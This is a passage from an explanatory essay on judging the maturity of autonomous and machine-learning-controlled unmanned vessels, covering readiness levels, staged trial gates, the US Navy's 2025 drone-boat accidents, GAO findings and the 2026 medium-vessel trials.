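| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A prototype avoids cooperating boats in an arranged trial |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | The full-size prototype avoids ordinary traffic in the intended waters |
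| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The vessel and its released software pass every acceptance test |
| 9 | The finished system has completed real missions | The vessel has completed surveys or transits for its owner |

Each step from level 4 to level 7 changes either what is tested or where it is tested. From 4 to 5, the team moves the same components from the laboratory to a relevant environment, which reproduces the conditions most likely to cause trouble. From 5 to 6, it replaces the separate components with a working prototype, and from 6 to 7 it takes the prototype to the place of real use. A technology moves up a level when reviewers agree that the demonstration took place as described.

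### Readiness levels for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted the technology readiness scale in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) because they thought developers usually train and test models on a handful of curated datasets and then rush them into use. Their version runs from 0 to 9 and adds requirements for data, review and later changes.

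The data must become more realistic as the level rises. Synthetic data are acceptable at Level 1, and simulated test environments at Level 2. From Level 4 onwards, the team needs real data that represent the intended use. At Level 6, the team also adds data from other sources, as well as inputs designed to make the model fail.

The ship-control policies of Zhang and colleagues and of Lesy and colleagues avoided traffic only in simulation, so neither would pass Level 4 on this scale. On the general scale, a developer could claim level 4 for the same work by calling a detailed simulator a laboratory, or level 5 by calling it a relevant environment.

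The review panel also grows. The head of the laboratory can approve Level 0 alone, but engineers from outside the research team join at Level 3. By Level 8, a panel representing everyone with a stake in the system reviews each requirement and its evidence. At Level 9, the owners repeat the review at regular intervals for as long as the system is in use.

Some of the higher-level tests would suit a vessel well. Level 7 includes metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. If the tester rotates a whole encounter by 90 degrees, including the wind and waves, the 50-metre vessel should make the same turn relative to the other ship. The tester can check this without a captain grading the manoeuvre. Mirroring the encounter would be a bad test, because the COLREGs treat port and starboard differently.

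The recommendation at Level 8 is to run the model in shadow mode. On a vessel, the learned planner would receive live sensor data and log its choices while a person or an older planner steered. This exposes the planner to real sensor noise and traffic at little risk. As with replayed traffic, though, the log can't show how other ships would have responded to the planner's own choices.

After deployment, the team has to monitor whether incoming data have drifted from the training data. Any change to a component sends the system back to Level 7 or earlier. If the owner of the 50-metre vessel updated its policy every six weeks, the vessel could stay at Level 9 for at most six weeks at a time.

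Lavin and colleagues also want each technology to come with a short "TRL card" listing its data, assumptions and known weak points. Their example card, for software that examines brain tissue, records the assumption that images in service come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. A vessel's card might name the radar model and its height above the water, so that a shipyard replacing the radar would know that the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

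The evidence for the framework comes from accounts of projects in fields such as medical imaging, waste recycling and particle physics. These are useful illustrations, but they don't compare teams that used the levels with similar teams that didn't. Misclassifying a photograph of waste is also far less dangerous than misidentifying a ferry.

### Three grades for one vessel

Specialists have kept adding scales to cover what the general one leaves out. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) tailors the levels to autonomous systems and summarises others for algorithms, manufacturing, commercialization and human readiness. For an unmanned vessel, three grades cover most of what a single number would hide:

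- Component maturity: the engine, radar, autopilot or planning software does its own job reliably.
- Behaviour maturity: the vessel does a stated thing, such as giving way to a crossing ship, throughout a stated operating envelope.
- Integration maturity: the vessel, its software, its communications and its operators work together, including when one of them fails.

Suppose the 50-metre vessel has an engine, a radar and an autopilot that merchant ships have used for years. Its policy has avoided one cooperating boat at a time in 20 offshore runs, but has met converging ferries only in simulation. During those runs, the developer's engineers sat at the remote-control station in place of the owner's staff. No one has yet tried the plan for one supervisor to watch four vessels in the strait.

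| | Survey work far offshore | Transit of a busy strait |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional components | 9 | 9 |
| Avoiding other ships | 6 | 4 |
| Vessel, software, link and supervisor together | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 6.7 | 5 |
| Lowest | 5 | 2 |

Nobody has tried the arrangement the whole transit depends on, even though the average maturity level for the strait suggests that components have worked in a relevant environment.

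The lowest grade should govern because the vessel needs every graded part to work at once. Suppose the machinery gets through a transit 99.9 percent of the time, the planner 97 percent and the supervision arrangement 80 percent. The vessel can't do better than 80 percent, and if the failures are independent it manages about 77.5 percent. A perfect engine would raise that to 77.6 percent, while improving supervision to 95 percent would raise it to about 92 percent.

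Lavin and colleagues also give a system the level of its lowest-rated part. Even this rule can overrate the system, because two finished parts can fail at the connection between them. Integration therefore needs its own test and grade.

The rule has an exception where a mature backup can do the same job. If a run-time monitor and a fallback have both reached level 7 in the strait, a planner at level 4 need not limit the vessel to level 4. The grade then applies to the whole collision-avoidance function, provided that the backup doesn't depend on the same radar tracks as the planner.

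### The Navy's test accidents of 2025

On 23 June 2025, an unmanned boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson, who said that, according to a preliminary investigation, the unmanned boat received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on, then accelerated past the support boat and overturned it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's operator, who declined medical attention. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review. It didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, and it wouldn't confirm the type of unmanned boat.

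Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, cites four anonymous sources who said that BlackSea Technologies built the towed boat. BlackSea makes the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot drone boat.

Katrina Manson gives the fullest version in her book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) excerpts. According to Manson, the boat was a GARC running software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Someone on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked its autonomy mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it sped away while still tied to the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control. L3Harris told Manson that the operator who caused the problem was not its employee.

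If this account is right, the distance-keeping behaviour might have passed every test in open water. A boat on a short tow line can't get 80 metres from the towboat, so the behaviour became dangerous as soon as it started outside its envelope. The distance rule doesn't explain everything, since Manson writes that the boat later turned back and advanced for reasons that remain unclear. The reported remedies were a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of the boat's current mode. Both changed how people and software work together, which testing the people or the software alone would not have covered.

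The collision followed in July, during another Navy test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second struck its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the impact, which two sources verified, and reported that Saronic made the stalled boat and BlackSea made the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the boats by sight as a Saronic Corsair and a GARC. The Navy and both companies declined to comment to Reuters.

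The video doesn't show what was controlling the moving boat. If its collision avoidance was running, it failed to avoid a stationary boat, one of the simplest encounters, and its behaviour deserves a low grade. If someone was steering by remote control, or had switched collision avoidance off for the test, the failure was in procedures or integration. The public accounts don't establish which of these happened, or whether a learned controller had any part in either accident.

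One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Reuters attributed this to only that person, but the account of the June accident is consistent with the Navy's statement. Two other people said the Pentagon had indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. The pause doesn't establish that the company's software was at fault.

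Breakdowns of this kind can happen even when the claims about each component are true. The boatbuilder can show that its hull obeys every valid command, and the software company can show that its program sends valid commands to many kinds of boat. L3Harris made roughly that claim to Manson after the accident. A buyer still needs evidence from the particular combination of boat, software version, radio link and operating procedure.

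Production figures don't supply the missing evidence either. According to The Maritime Executive, BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by the time of the collision, but that is evidence of mature manufacturing.

A year later, the American military had used Corsairs in combat. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that three of them struck a maintenance facility at an Iranian naval base. This real mission may put the Corsair at level 9 for attacks of that kind, but a wartime strike on a fixed target is poor evidence that a boat can share a harbour safely.

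The best-documented integration failure involved a smaller civilian craft. In August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a 16-foot research USV on Lake Erie. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* summarises the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The USV was in a mode designed to hold its position, under a remote pilot working from home, with its navigation cameras off. It stood one foot above the water in three-foot waves. AIS would have revealed the USV, but the recreational boat's AIS was off, and the law didn't require AIS. The investigators found that the USV had no proper lookout and its operators had not monitored it adequately. Holding position was a simple behaviour, and nothing in the summary suggests that it failed.

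### What the Government Accountability Office wanted before purchase

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had examined the Navy's planning three years before the California accidents. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (Moldafsky and Fish, 2022) covers four prototype efforts, two for surface vessels and two for undersea vehicles. GAO found that none of the test strategies or prototyping plans the Navy provided had measurable criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready for the next phase. The Navy had been operating Sea Hunter and Seahawk without such criteria since fiscal year 2020.

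Navy officials answered that it was too early to set them. Moldafsky and Fish point out that three of the four efforts had been running for almost three years, while Defense Department guidance recommends planning the transition in the first. GAO wanted four things in place before the Navy committed large sums:

- milestones and metrics that describe when each prototype is ready to move on
- a schedule that delivers test results before the purchase decisions that depend on them
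- a plan linking each immature technology to the range, endurance and other requirements it has to meet
- a plan for using the prototypes to develop safety certifications

The certifications matter especially for integration. On a crewed ship, the crew completes some of them by showing that it can operate the vessel safely. Navy engineers told GAO that software would have to meet adapted versions of those certifications before military use, and officials expected the work to take several years.

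Spending was also uneven. The Navy had spent about $1.9 billion on unmanned maritime systems since 2015, but had requested only $293 million for the shared software, data and simulation those systems need. Officials admitted that it was harder to win support for these than for a vessel, because they aren't tangible products. This imbalance will tend to produce hulls and engines more mature than the systems that control them.

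GAO made seven recommendations. According to its status notes of September 2024, five remained open, one was partly addressed and one was closed because circumstances had changed. The partly addressed one concerned key technologies and their maturity, which the Navy had assessed for some prototypes but not all. The Navy said it already had criteria for moving prototypes on, in the form of "knowledge points", but GAO judged these "vague and subjective". GAO was still waiting for evidence of how prototype results would shape the certifications.

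GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a classified report from March 2025, adds the criticism that the Navy fixed the requirements for its largest unmanned vessels too early. Leading companies instead revise theirs in response to what they have demonstrated. This is compatible with the previous criticism, because a programme can set the pass mark for the next trial before it starts and still let the result change what the final vessel has to do, but it shouldn't lower the pass mark after seeing the result.

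In late 2025 the Navy moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into one, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. For the 2026 medium-vessel trials, that office is leaving developers to produce a working vessel first. It still has to write common readiness criteria, though it can apply them more easily than 25 separate offices could.

### Optimistic scoring, and what the levels are still good for

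GAO's complaint about vague criteria can apply to readiness levels too. The levels are ordinal, so they rank technologies without measuring the distance between them. Going from level 3 to 4 may take a month, while going from 6 to 7 may take five years, so the averages in the table above have no real meaning.

The wording leaves room for optimistic ratings. A developer who needs funding can call a calm bay a relevant environment for a vessel meant for the North Atlantic. Teams can also reuse another programme's ratings. Moldafsky and Fish found that the Navy's programme for an extra-large undersea vehicle took its readiness levels from a similar programme's assessment. The Navy programme planned to mature its technology by following work elsewhere, although the technologies Navy scientists were developing differed from those in the vehicle.

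Automating the scores would not necessarily make them less optimistic. *RAIL* (2026) proposes an automatic classifier of AI readiness, but any classifier trained on people's past grades would reproduce their optimism.

A maturity level also does not specify a failure rate. One successful demonstration can be enough to claim level 7, just as one run was enough to pass the Navy's 720-hour engine test. A single success is weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

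A properly stated maturity level commits the developer to a particular demonstration in a particular environment, and other people can check both. Nobody can refute the claim that a planner is "mature", but the claim that it is "at level 7 for the strait" is false if the vessel has never met ordinary traffic there. This works only if developers report the description along with the number and someone outside their team confirms it.

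For the 50-metre vessel, a useful entry might read: "Level 7, offshore survey. The full-size vessel, running the current policy, correctly avoided all 40 ships it met one at a time in waves below 1.5 metres, with one of the owner's supervisors watching." A buyer can calculate from this, with 95 percent confidence, that the vessel will correctly avoid the other ship in at least 93 percent of similar encounters. The buyer can also see that the entry contains no evidence about fog, several ships at once, or a supervisor watching four vessels.

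## Staged milestones: widening the use as evidence accumulates

A vessel that has avoided 40 ships offshore, one at a time, has no record in a busy strait, and it can get one only by operating there. Developers therefore widen the permitted use in stages. At a milestone gate between stages, someone checks stated evidence before letting the vessel do more.

### What goes into a gate

A usable gate has five parts, and the people running the trial should write them all down before the stage starts:

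- Entry conditions: the evidence the vessel already has, and the exact software, hull and supervision it applies to.
- Permitted use: where the vessel may go, in what traffic and weather, and who can stop it.
- Evidence: what the testers will record, and how they will count it.
- Exit criteria: the results that open the next stage.
- Retreat conditions: the events that send the vessel back, and how far.

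Conditions for moving back a stage are easy to leave out. After a near miss, people who want the trial to continue can usually find a reason to call it a special case, and sometimes they are right. They have much less to argue about if they agreed beforehand that after any pass within a quarter of a mile, the vessel goes back to operating with an escort boat.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. If a developer takes the crew off, moves to new waters and doubles the speed in the same week, and the vessel then turns the wrong way, it will be hard to tell which change caused the error.

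### A ladder for the 50-metre vessel

To work in the busy strait, the hypothetical 50-metre vessel needs a controller that makes at most one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, and a run-time monitor and fallback that catch at least 99 percent of those errors. Either claim could be wrong, so to have 99 percent confidence in both, the owner needs 99.5 percent confidence in each. To reach that, the controller must run for about 5,300 hours without a dangerous error, and the monitor and fallback must catch 528 dangerous errors in a row.

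The stages below produce that evidence. A dangerous error is a manoeuvre that, without intervention, would have brought the vessel within half a nautical mile of another ship or forced that ship to act.

| Stage | Permitted use | Exit criterion | Retreat condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None at sea | No failure in 456,000 encounters drawn from strait traffic and never used in training | Any failure: retrain, then test on new encounters |
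| Crew aboard | Controller steers near cooperating boats, and a crew can take the wheel | 59 straight encounters that passed in simulation also pass at sea | One fails: back to simulation |
| Escort boat | Nobody aboard, and an escort within a mile can stop the vessel | 528 straight rescues after testers feed in bad commands | A rescue fails or the escort has to step in: back to crew aboard |
| Open water | One remote supervisor per vessel, far offshore, with the escort an hour away | 1,000 hours without a dangerous error, including 59 deliberate link failures handled safely | A dangerous error or a mishandled link failure: back to escort boat |
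| Traffic | The strait, with one supervisor per vessel and an escort in sight | 5,300 hours without a dangerous error by the controller | Another ship has to turn or slow down for the vessel: back to open water |
| Unescorted mission | Whole transits with no escort, and one supervisor for up to four vessels | 59 straight planted alarms answered within a minute | Two genuine rescues within 100 hours: back to traffic |

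The escort moves back within sight of the vessel for the traffic stage, because traffic is the new difficulty and the owner should not introduce it while also removing a safeguard.

If nothing goes wrong, the vessel needs about ten days with a crew aboard, at six encounters a day, and 53 days with the escort, at ten rescues a day. Open water takes another 42 days. Four identical vessels running day and night would finish the traffic stage in 55 days, though an owner who wants the record to include winter gales and fog would spread those hours over a year. The first unescorted mission therefore comes after about 160 days at the earliest. The policy has to stay frozen for at least five months, so a developer who updates it every six weeks would never reach that mission.

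The traffic gate fails good controllers too often, a flaw designers should look for in any gate. Suppose a controller is ten times better than it needs to be, averaging one dangerous error per 10,000 hours. It has a 59 percent chance of completing 5,300 hours without one. If good vessels fail four times in ten, managers will soon ask for waivers. Allowing one error and lengthening the stage to 7,430 hours gives the same 99.5 percent confidence and raises the good controller's chance of passing to 83 percent. The owner has to choose this version before the stage begins and relax the retreat condition to match.

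The retreat condition for the unescorted mission, two or more dangerous errors in 100 hours, also comes from a calculation. A controller that makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours will trigger a false alarm in about one of every 214 such periods, or once in nearly two and a half years of running. If the rate rises to one in 50 hours, each period has a 59 percent chance of triggering the retreat, so the owner would find out within days or weeks.

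### The Navy's 2026 medium-vessel trials

The US Navy's Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) programme put several companies through a gate in 2026. The Navy opened it on 26 March, after cancelling a programme for a craft with a narrower mission. Richards and The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* lists the main requirements. The vessel had to be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in waves of up to about 8 feet. It also needed room for two or more 40-foot containers, with a payload of as much as 25 metric tons. The Navy told bidders it no longer wanted to pay industry to build prototypes, so companies had to bring technology that already existed.

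Twenty-five companies or teams made offers. National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail review of each written proposal, covering the vessel's design, the company's readiness to manufacture it and its plan for the at-sea test. Seven advanced, and the U.S. Navy (2026) named them on 29 May: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII). Each would receive $15 million and become eligible for a production order if its vessel completed the test. The Navy planned to test from June to October.

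The testing assessed whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, navigate autonomously under the COLREGs and complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's report on the Navy's September statement. Christopher Miller, the acting head of the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems office, said the long mission required the vessels to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a command station, The Vanguard USA reports.

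The limit of one input is the best feature of this test because it stopped operators from quietly correcting mistakes. The run is short and averages about 14 knots, while the full requirement of 2,500 miles at 25 knots would take 100 hours. A vessel that broke down once every 26 hours on average would still complete the run 37 percent of the time. As with the Navy's engine tests, showing 90 percent reliability would take 29 successful runs in a row, or about a month at sea. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts each company made.

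The public sources give even less detail on traffic. Govly's *Navy Solicitation for Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Prototype Development and Testing* (2026), a copy of the notice with a summary, lists a test plan as attachment J-5 but does not reproduce it. Neither the notice nor the accounts of the awards by ExecutiveGov, The Vanguard USA and Military Times give a pass mark for perception or COLREGs behaviour. An outsider therefore cannot tell how many encounters a vessel had to handle, or how many it could get wrong. According to the summary, the vendor runs the tests, supplies the boats that play the other traffic and reports the data, under government oversight. A company that arranges its own encounters has a reason to choose ones its vessel can handle, so the value of the results depends heavily on how closely the Navy specified and watched the tests.

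On 29 September the Navy ordered 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million. It expects the first before the end of fiscal year 2027. Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines met the terms of their prototype agreements and will receive $15 million each.

Sources disagree about whether Birdon completed the testing. Military Times lists it among the companies that did. The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, reports that Birdon took part but didn't meet the requirements, and the Navy's statement, as ExecutiveGov relays it, doesn't include Birdon among the companies that completed their projects. The reported payments are more consistent with Birdon falling short, since the Navy had promised $15 million to every company whose vessel succeeded and none of these accounts reports Birdon receiving it.

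Miller said the Navy based the orders on a mix of autonomy performance, design, production schedule and cost. That is a reasonable way to choose among vessels that have already passed the test, but a bad way to decide which vessels pass, because a low price could then make up for poor collision avoidance. The Navy seems to have made the two decisions separately, since six companies passed the test and only three won orders.

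These accounts give no information on how much of any vessel's autonomy is learned. HII, for example, will use its own Odyssey software. The trial results would look the same whether Odyssey's planner was a trained network or a set of written rules, so they are evidence about autonomy in general.

Six days before the awards, the Navy invited companies to an easier second phase, which does not require high speed or refuelling at sea. Testing could begin as early as 16 November, and the Navy will assess proposals as they arrive over five years. Miller told reporters that he wanted to ease the more challenging requirements to keep "a healthy competitive industrial base".

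This may not lower the safety standard, because speed and refuelling describe what a vessel can do for the fleet, and a slower vessel has more time to avoid a collision. But a vessel tested only at low speed should be approved only for low speed, and the evidence for vessels from the two phases will differ.

### What the lawsuits tested

The Navy eliminated 18 of the 25 entrants in the written review and apparently only one of the remaining seven in the sea trial. Two of the 18, Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy, sued, arguing that the Navy had failed to follow its own requirements (Military Times, *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV*, 2026).

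The Court of Federal Claims held on 29 October that it could hear the case, even though the Navy had used a type of agreement that is exempt from most procurement law. Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On* (2026) quotes the judge as linking the trials to the purchase because the prototype competition was the only route to the final contract. Other judges on the court have ruled differently on such agreements, and this decision does not bind them.

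The court ruled for Saildrone in a decision on the exclusions, issued under seal on 30 October and published on 4 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* (2026). The Navy had eliminated the company because a summary sheet listed loaded weights above the vessel's stated maximum, but had advanced Sea Machines despite a similar discrepancy. The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN’s New Procurement Evaluation Program* (2026) adds that, by Saildrone's account, the Navy dropped two other grounds for disqualification after the company filed its challenge.

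The Navy now has 60 days to re-evaluate Saildrone's proposal. Until it does, it can't commit more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. The 30 vessels already ordered cost about $1.2 billion, which is under that limit.

The judge found that the Navy had applied one standard to Saildrone and another to a competitor, but did not decide whether Saildrone's vessel was safe or ready. A gate with sound criteria can still fail if the agency applies them unevenly.

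The court ruled against Blue Water, finding it reasonable for the Navy to reject the catamaran the company proposed to test as unrepresentative of its production design, a single-hulled vessel with a sharp vertical bow. Military Times reports that the Navy had planned the trials around surrogate vessels, so the question was how far a surrogate may differ from the vessel the fleet will receive. The difference is large for collision avoidance because a catamaran and a single-hulled vessel turn and slow down differently. A planner that allows the right distance for one may turn too late in the other.

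### Seahawk's nine years, and Yara Birkeland's missed dates

Seahawk went from contract to deployment in nine years. The Navy hired Leidos in 2017 to improve on Sea Hunter, using lessons from that vessel's early trials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. Leidos kept the three-hulled form and re-engineered the machinery to run for months without a crew. Meanwhile, Sea Hunter reached the escort stage, and Leidos announced in 2019 that it had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody aboard except for short visits by people from an escort vessel to check its electrical and propulsion systems.

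The Navy received Seahawk in 2021. Two years later, according to Richards, four prototypes, including Sea Hunter and Seahawk, spent five months in the Pacific and covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under autonomous control. OKdiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) reports that Seahawk moved from prototype to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026.

Seahawk then joined the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. Leidos announced this on 8 September, but The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that the carrier left San Diego in late September, and The Maritime Executive dates the departure to 8 October. Leidos may have counted exercises before the deployment, such as the refuelling practice between Seahawk and a destroyer that the Navy photographed in September.

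This is a recognisable sequence of stages, but it lacks the measurable exit criteria that GAO asked for in 2022. Leidos lists capabilities that Seahawk has demonstrated, including finding its waypoints without GPS and switching to another radio path when the main one fails. These are the right things to test before a long deployment, but the company's list does not give the number of trials or failures.

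ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) also reports Leidos's total of more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation across its vessels and software. Those hours would be about 60 percent of the failure-free hours the invented vessel needs for its offshore survey work if a single version of the software had run them all, but they span more than a decade, so there was surely more than one version. The Straits Times reports that the carrier group is heading for the Middle East, and a record built mainly in the Pacific provides little evidence of how the vessels would handle the traffic and threats there.

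The plan for Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian electric container ship about 80 metres long, set a year for each stage of autonomy. When the fertiliser company Yara and its technology partner Kongsberg announced the ship in 2017, they planned to sail it with a crew in 2018, control it remotely in 2019 and have it ready for fully autonomous operation from 2020. The shipyard delivered it in late 2020, after a pause that Yara attributed to the pandemic. It began commercial voyages in 2022, still with a crew, at the start of a planned two-year trial of its autonomous systems. By then the earliest date for removing the crew had moved from 2020 to 2024.

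The missed dates were embarrassing, but keeping the crew aboard was the safe response because the schedule had called for removing them before the evidence supported it. The American prototypes seemed riskier, yet they began operating without crews sooner, probably in part because they sailed in emptier waters. Yara Birkeland's route is only a few miles long, but it runs through a Norwegian fjord system with ferries and leisure boats, while a prototype in mid-Pacific can go for days without meeting another vessel.

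### Why go in stages

Staging limits the harm if the developers' estimate of the error rate is wrong. Suppose they believe that their controller makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, but the true rate is one in 500. Ten vessels sent directly to the strait would make about 175 dangerous errors in a year of continuous running, and the monitor would have to catch every one. If errors are as frequent in open water, where few ships are nearby, the open-water stage has an 86 percent chance of producing at least one in its first 1,000 hours.

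Each stage also produces data that the previous one could not. Simulated ferries follow their programming and cooperating boats follow the test plan, so only the strait shows how the vessel handles ferry captains who are trying to make up time. During trials, the owner can revoke the vessel's permission to sail within minutes, whereas a production order is much harder to reverse. The Navy's September awards committed it to 30 hulls, but the announcements do not specify which waters and traffic a delivered vessel may enter, or with how much supervision. Those decisions can still come in stages, and the hulls will eventually be useful even if the software needs another year.

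### Hazards that the early stages never meet

Critics of staging can point out that a vessel may pass every early stage without encountering the conditions under which it will fail. For example, the drone boat that overturned its towboat in 2025 had a distance-keeping rule that was apparently dangerous only under tow.

Safeguards can also change the test conditions. A ferry captain who sees an unmanned vessel with an escort boat may give both a wide berth, then pass closer once the escort has gone. The controller then has its first very close encounter on its first day without an escort.

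Part of the answer is to introduce the hazards of later stages while the safeguards are still in place. Testers can cut the communications link while the escort is alongside, or have the escort drop far enough back that other crews don't notice it. For example, Shephard Media reports that operators deliberately ran a T38 Devil Ray on one of its two engines for two days during an eight-day voyage off California. GovCIO Media's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* adds that the boat dealt with rough seas, commercial traffic and long periods of restricted communications.

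The objection still has some force, because a hazard that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours has a 59 percent chance of not appearing during the 5,300-hour traffic stage. Staging can only ensure that few vessels are at sea when the hazard first appears, and that the fallback has already worked in conditions nearly as bad.

### When the calendar opens the gate

The Navy went from solicitation to production orders in six months, and it had promised delivery in fiscal 2027 from the start. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao described the awards as a message to industry to "build fast, deliver on time". Rebecca Gassler, who had led the programme, lost her job on 5 August, during the trials, and Miller was in charge when the Navy announced its orders eight weeks later. Military Times reports nothing to suggest that this affected the results. But programme leaders are sometimes replaced during trials,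 and a successor under pressure to deliver can reinterpret any unwritten criterion.

There is some evidence that the gate was a real requirement. Birdon apparently failed it, losing $15 million and a chance at a large order, and the Navy bought from only three of the six companies that passed. But outsiders can't check how hard the test was. Six of seven companies passed, which could mean either that the test was easy or that the companies were strong.

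A gate can work if the trial's managers protect it from schedule pressure, although critics tend to dismiss gates as theatre. The managers can publish the exit criteria before the trial starts, or at least lodge them with someone not responsible for the delivery date. They can record every waiver with a name and a reason. They can also leave time for a failed stage, which is where most plans go wrong. If the 160-day ladder has a delivery date on day 161, the first failed rescue will lead to a dispute about whether it counted. Yara Birkeland's backers publicly missed their dates and kept the crew, so a gate can hold under schedule pressure, at least when an accident would be very visible and the cargo can travel another way.

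### The supervisor who keeps saving the vessel

Overrides make failures hard to count, and they can also let a weak controller pass a gate. If a cautious supervisor overrides every close crossing, the controller can reach the end of the traffic stage without completing one itself. Its faults then appear all at once when the escort is gone and the supervisor has four vessels to watch.

Mileage totals have the same problem. The four Pacific prototypes covered 46,651 miles, mostly under autonomous control. If people steered 5 percent of that distance, they steered about 2,300 miles, which may well have been the crowded miles near harbours.

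Under the ladder, every override therefore counts as a dangerous error unless a simulator replay shows that the vessel would have passed safely. Supervisors may dislike the rule because it counts a sensible precaution against the vessel, and some will hesitate to take over. Hesitation is dangerous, so testers should never ask them to wait. It is better to arrange encounters with cooperating boats, where the supervisor can agree to intervene only at a set distance and the other crew knows what to expect. The Navy's limit of one input over 26 hours was a stricter version of the same idea.

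Planted alarms also test the supervisor. By the final stage, the main human risk is that a supervisor who has watched the vessel operate correctly for months will be slow to notice when it doesn't.

### Learning by putting vessels in the fleet

Richards has a different complaint, that designers can use a gate to check only what they thought to ask about. He wants prototypes to go to sea repeatedly with destroyers, supply ships and Marines, so that sailors can find out what the vessels are good for and send back corrections before the Navy finalizes its requirements.

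His best evidence comes from the 1920s, when nobody knew what aircraft carriers were for. Captain Joseph Reeves used the experimental carrier USS Langley to try new ways of loading the deck and a faster pace of flying, over the objections of aviators who thought his methods dangerous. In a 1929 fleet exercise, he took the carrier Saratoga on a high-speed run and launched a mock dawn attack on the Panama Canal. The exercise taught the Navy two things that no engineering test would have. The attack showed what a carrier could do on its own, and Saratoga was also ruled sunk three times, which showed how vulnerable a carrier was without proper escorts.

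He also cites Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Forces that used the systems found applications the planners had missed. But by January 2026, the programme had fielded only hundreds.

This is a strong argument for getting vessels to sailors early, but a much weaker one for skipping gates, because learning how to use a vessel and learning how often it fails require different evidence. A five-month cruise may show that a USV is more useful as a scout than as a missile carrier, but it probably won't show whether the collision-avoidance software fails once in 1,000 hours or once in 10,000. The crew of a passing trawler also doesn't know it is part of an experiment, as the aviators on Langley did.

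Fleet exercises can work well as stages in the ladder. The vessel sails with the strike group inside its approved envelope, the sailors try whatever they like within it, and the testers log the encounters. To go faster or closer in, the sailors request a wider envelope, and that request goes through a gate. Richards is surely right that they should also be able to change the requirement itself, as long as the change applies only from the next trial.

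### Changes that send a vessel back

Evidence belongs to a particular combination of software, hull and envelope, so a change to any of them can reopen a gate that the vessel has already passed. For the 50-metre vessel, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Return to | What has to be shown again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Simulation | Simulated encounters, then paired runs at sea, then the 5,300 hours in traffic |
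| New hull form, or a much heavier load than any tested | Crew aboard, after updating the simulator | How the vessel turns and slows |
| New radar or camera | Crew aboard | Which boats it detects, and at what range |
| Higher speed limit | Crew aboard | Paired runs at the new speed, then rescues |
| New monitor or fallback | Escort boat | The 528 rescues |
| New control-station display | Open water | Handling of link failures and planted alarms |
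| Busier or unfamiliar waters | Traffic | Hours in the new waters, with an escort |
| More vessels per supervisor | Unescorted mission, at the old number | Planted alarms, adding one vessel at a time |

A fleet that goes back to an earlier milestone may not have to repeat every stage. After retraining, the earlier rescues still count as long as the new policy makes the same kinds of mistake, but the traffic hours don't. Retraining therefore adds at least 55 days with escorts for a fleet of four. That gives the owner a good reason to release improvements in batches, once or twice a year, and to run the regression tests first.

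Speed needs its own row because it is easy to treat a higher speed as a change of setting rather than a wider use. The invented vessel needs 76 seconds to detect a danger, switch to the fallback and complete the manoeuvre. If the USV is making 14 knots, the average of the Navy's long run, and another ship is approaching at 15 knots, the two vessels close by about 1,130 metres in that time. If the USV is making 25 knots, they close by about 1,560 metres. A monitor tuned for the slower speed would then act more than 400 metres too late.

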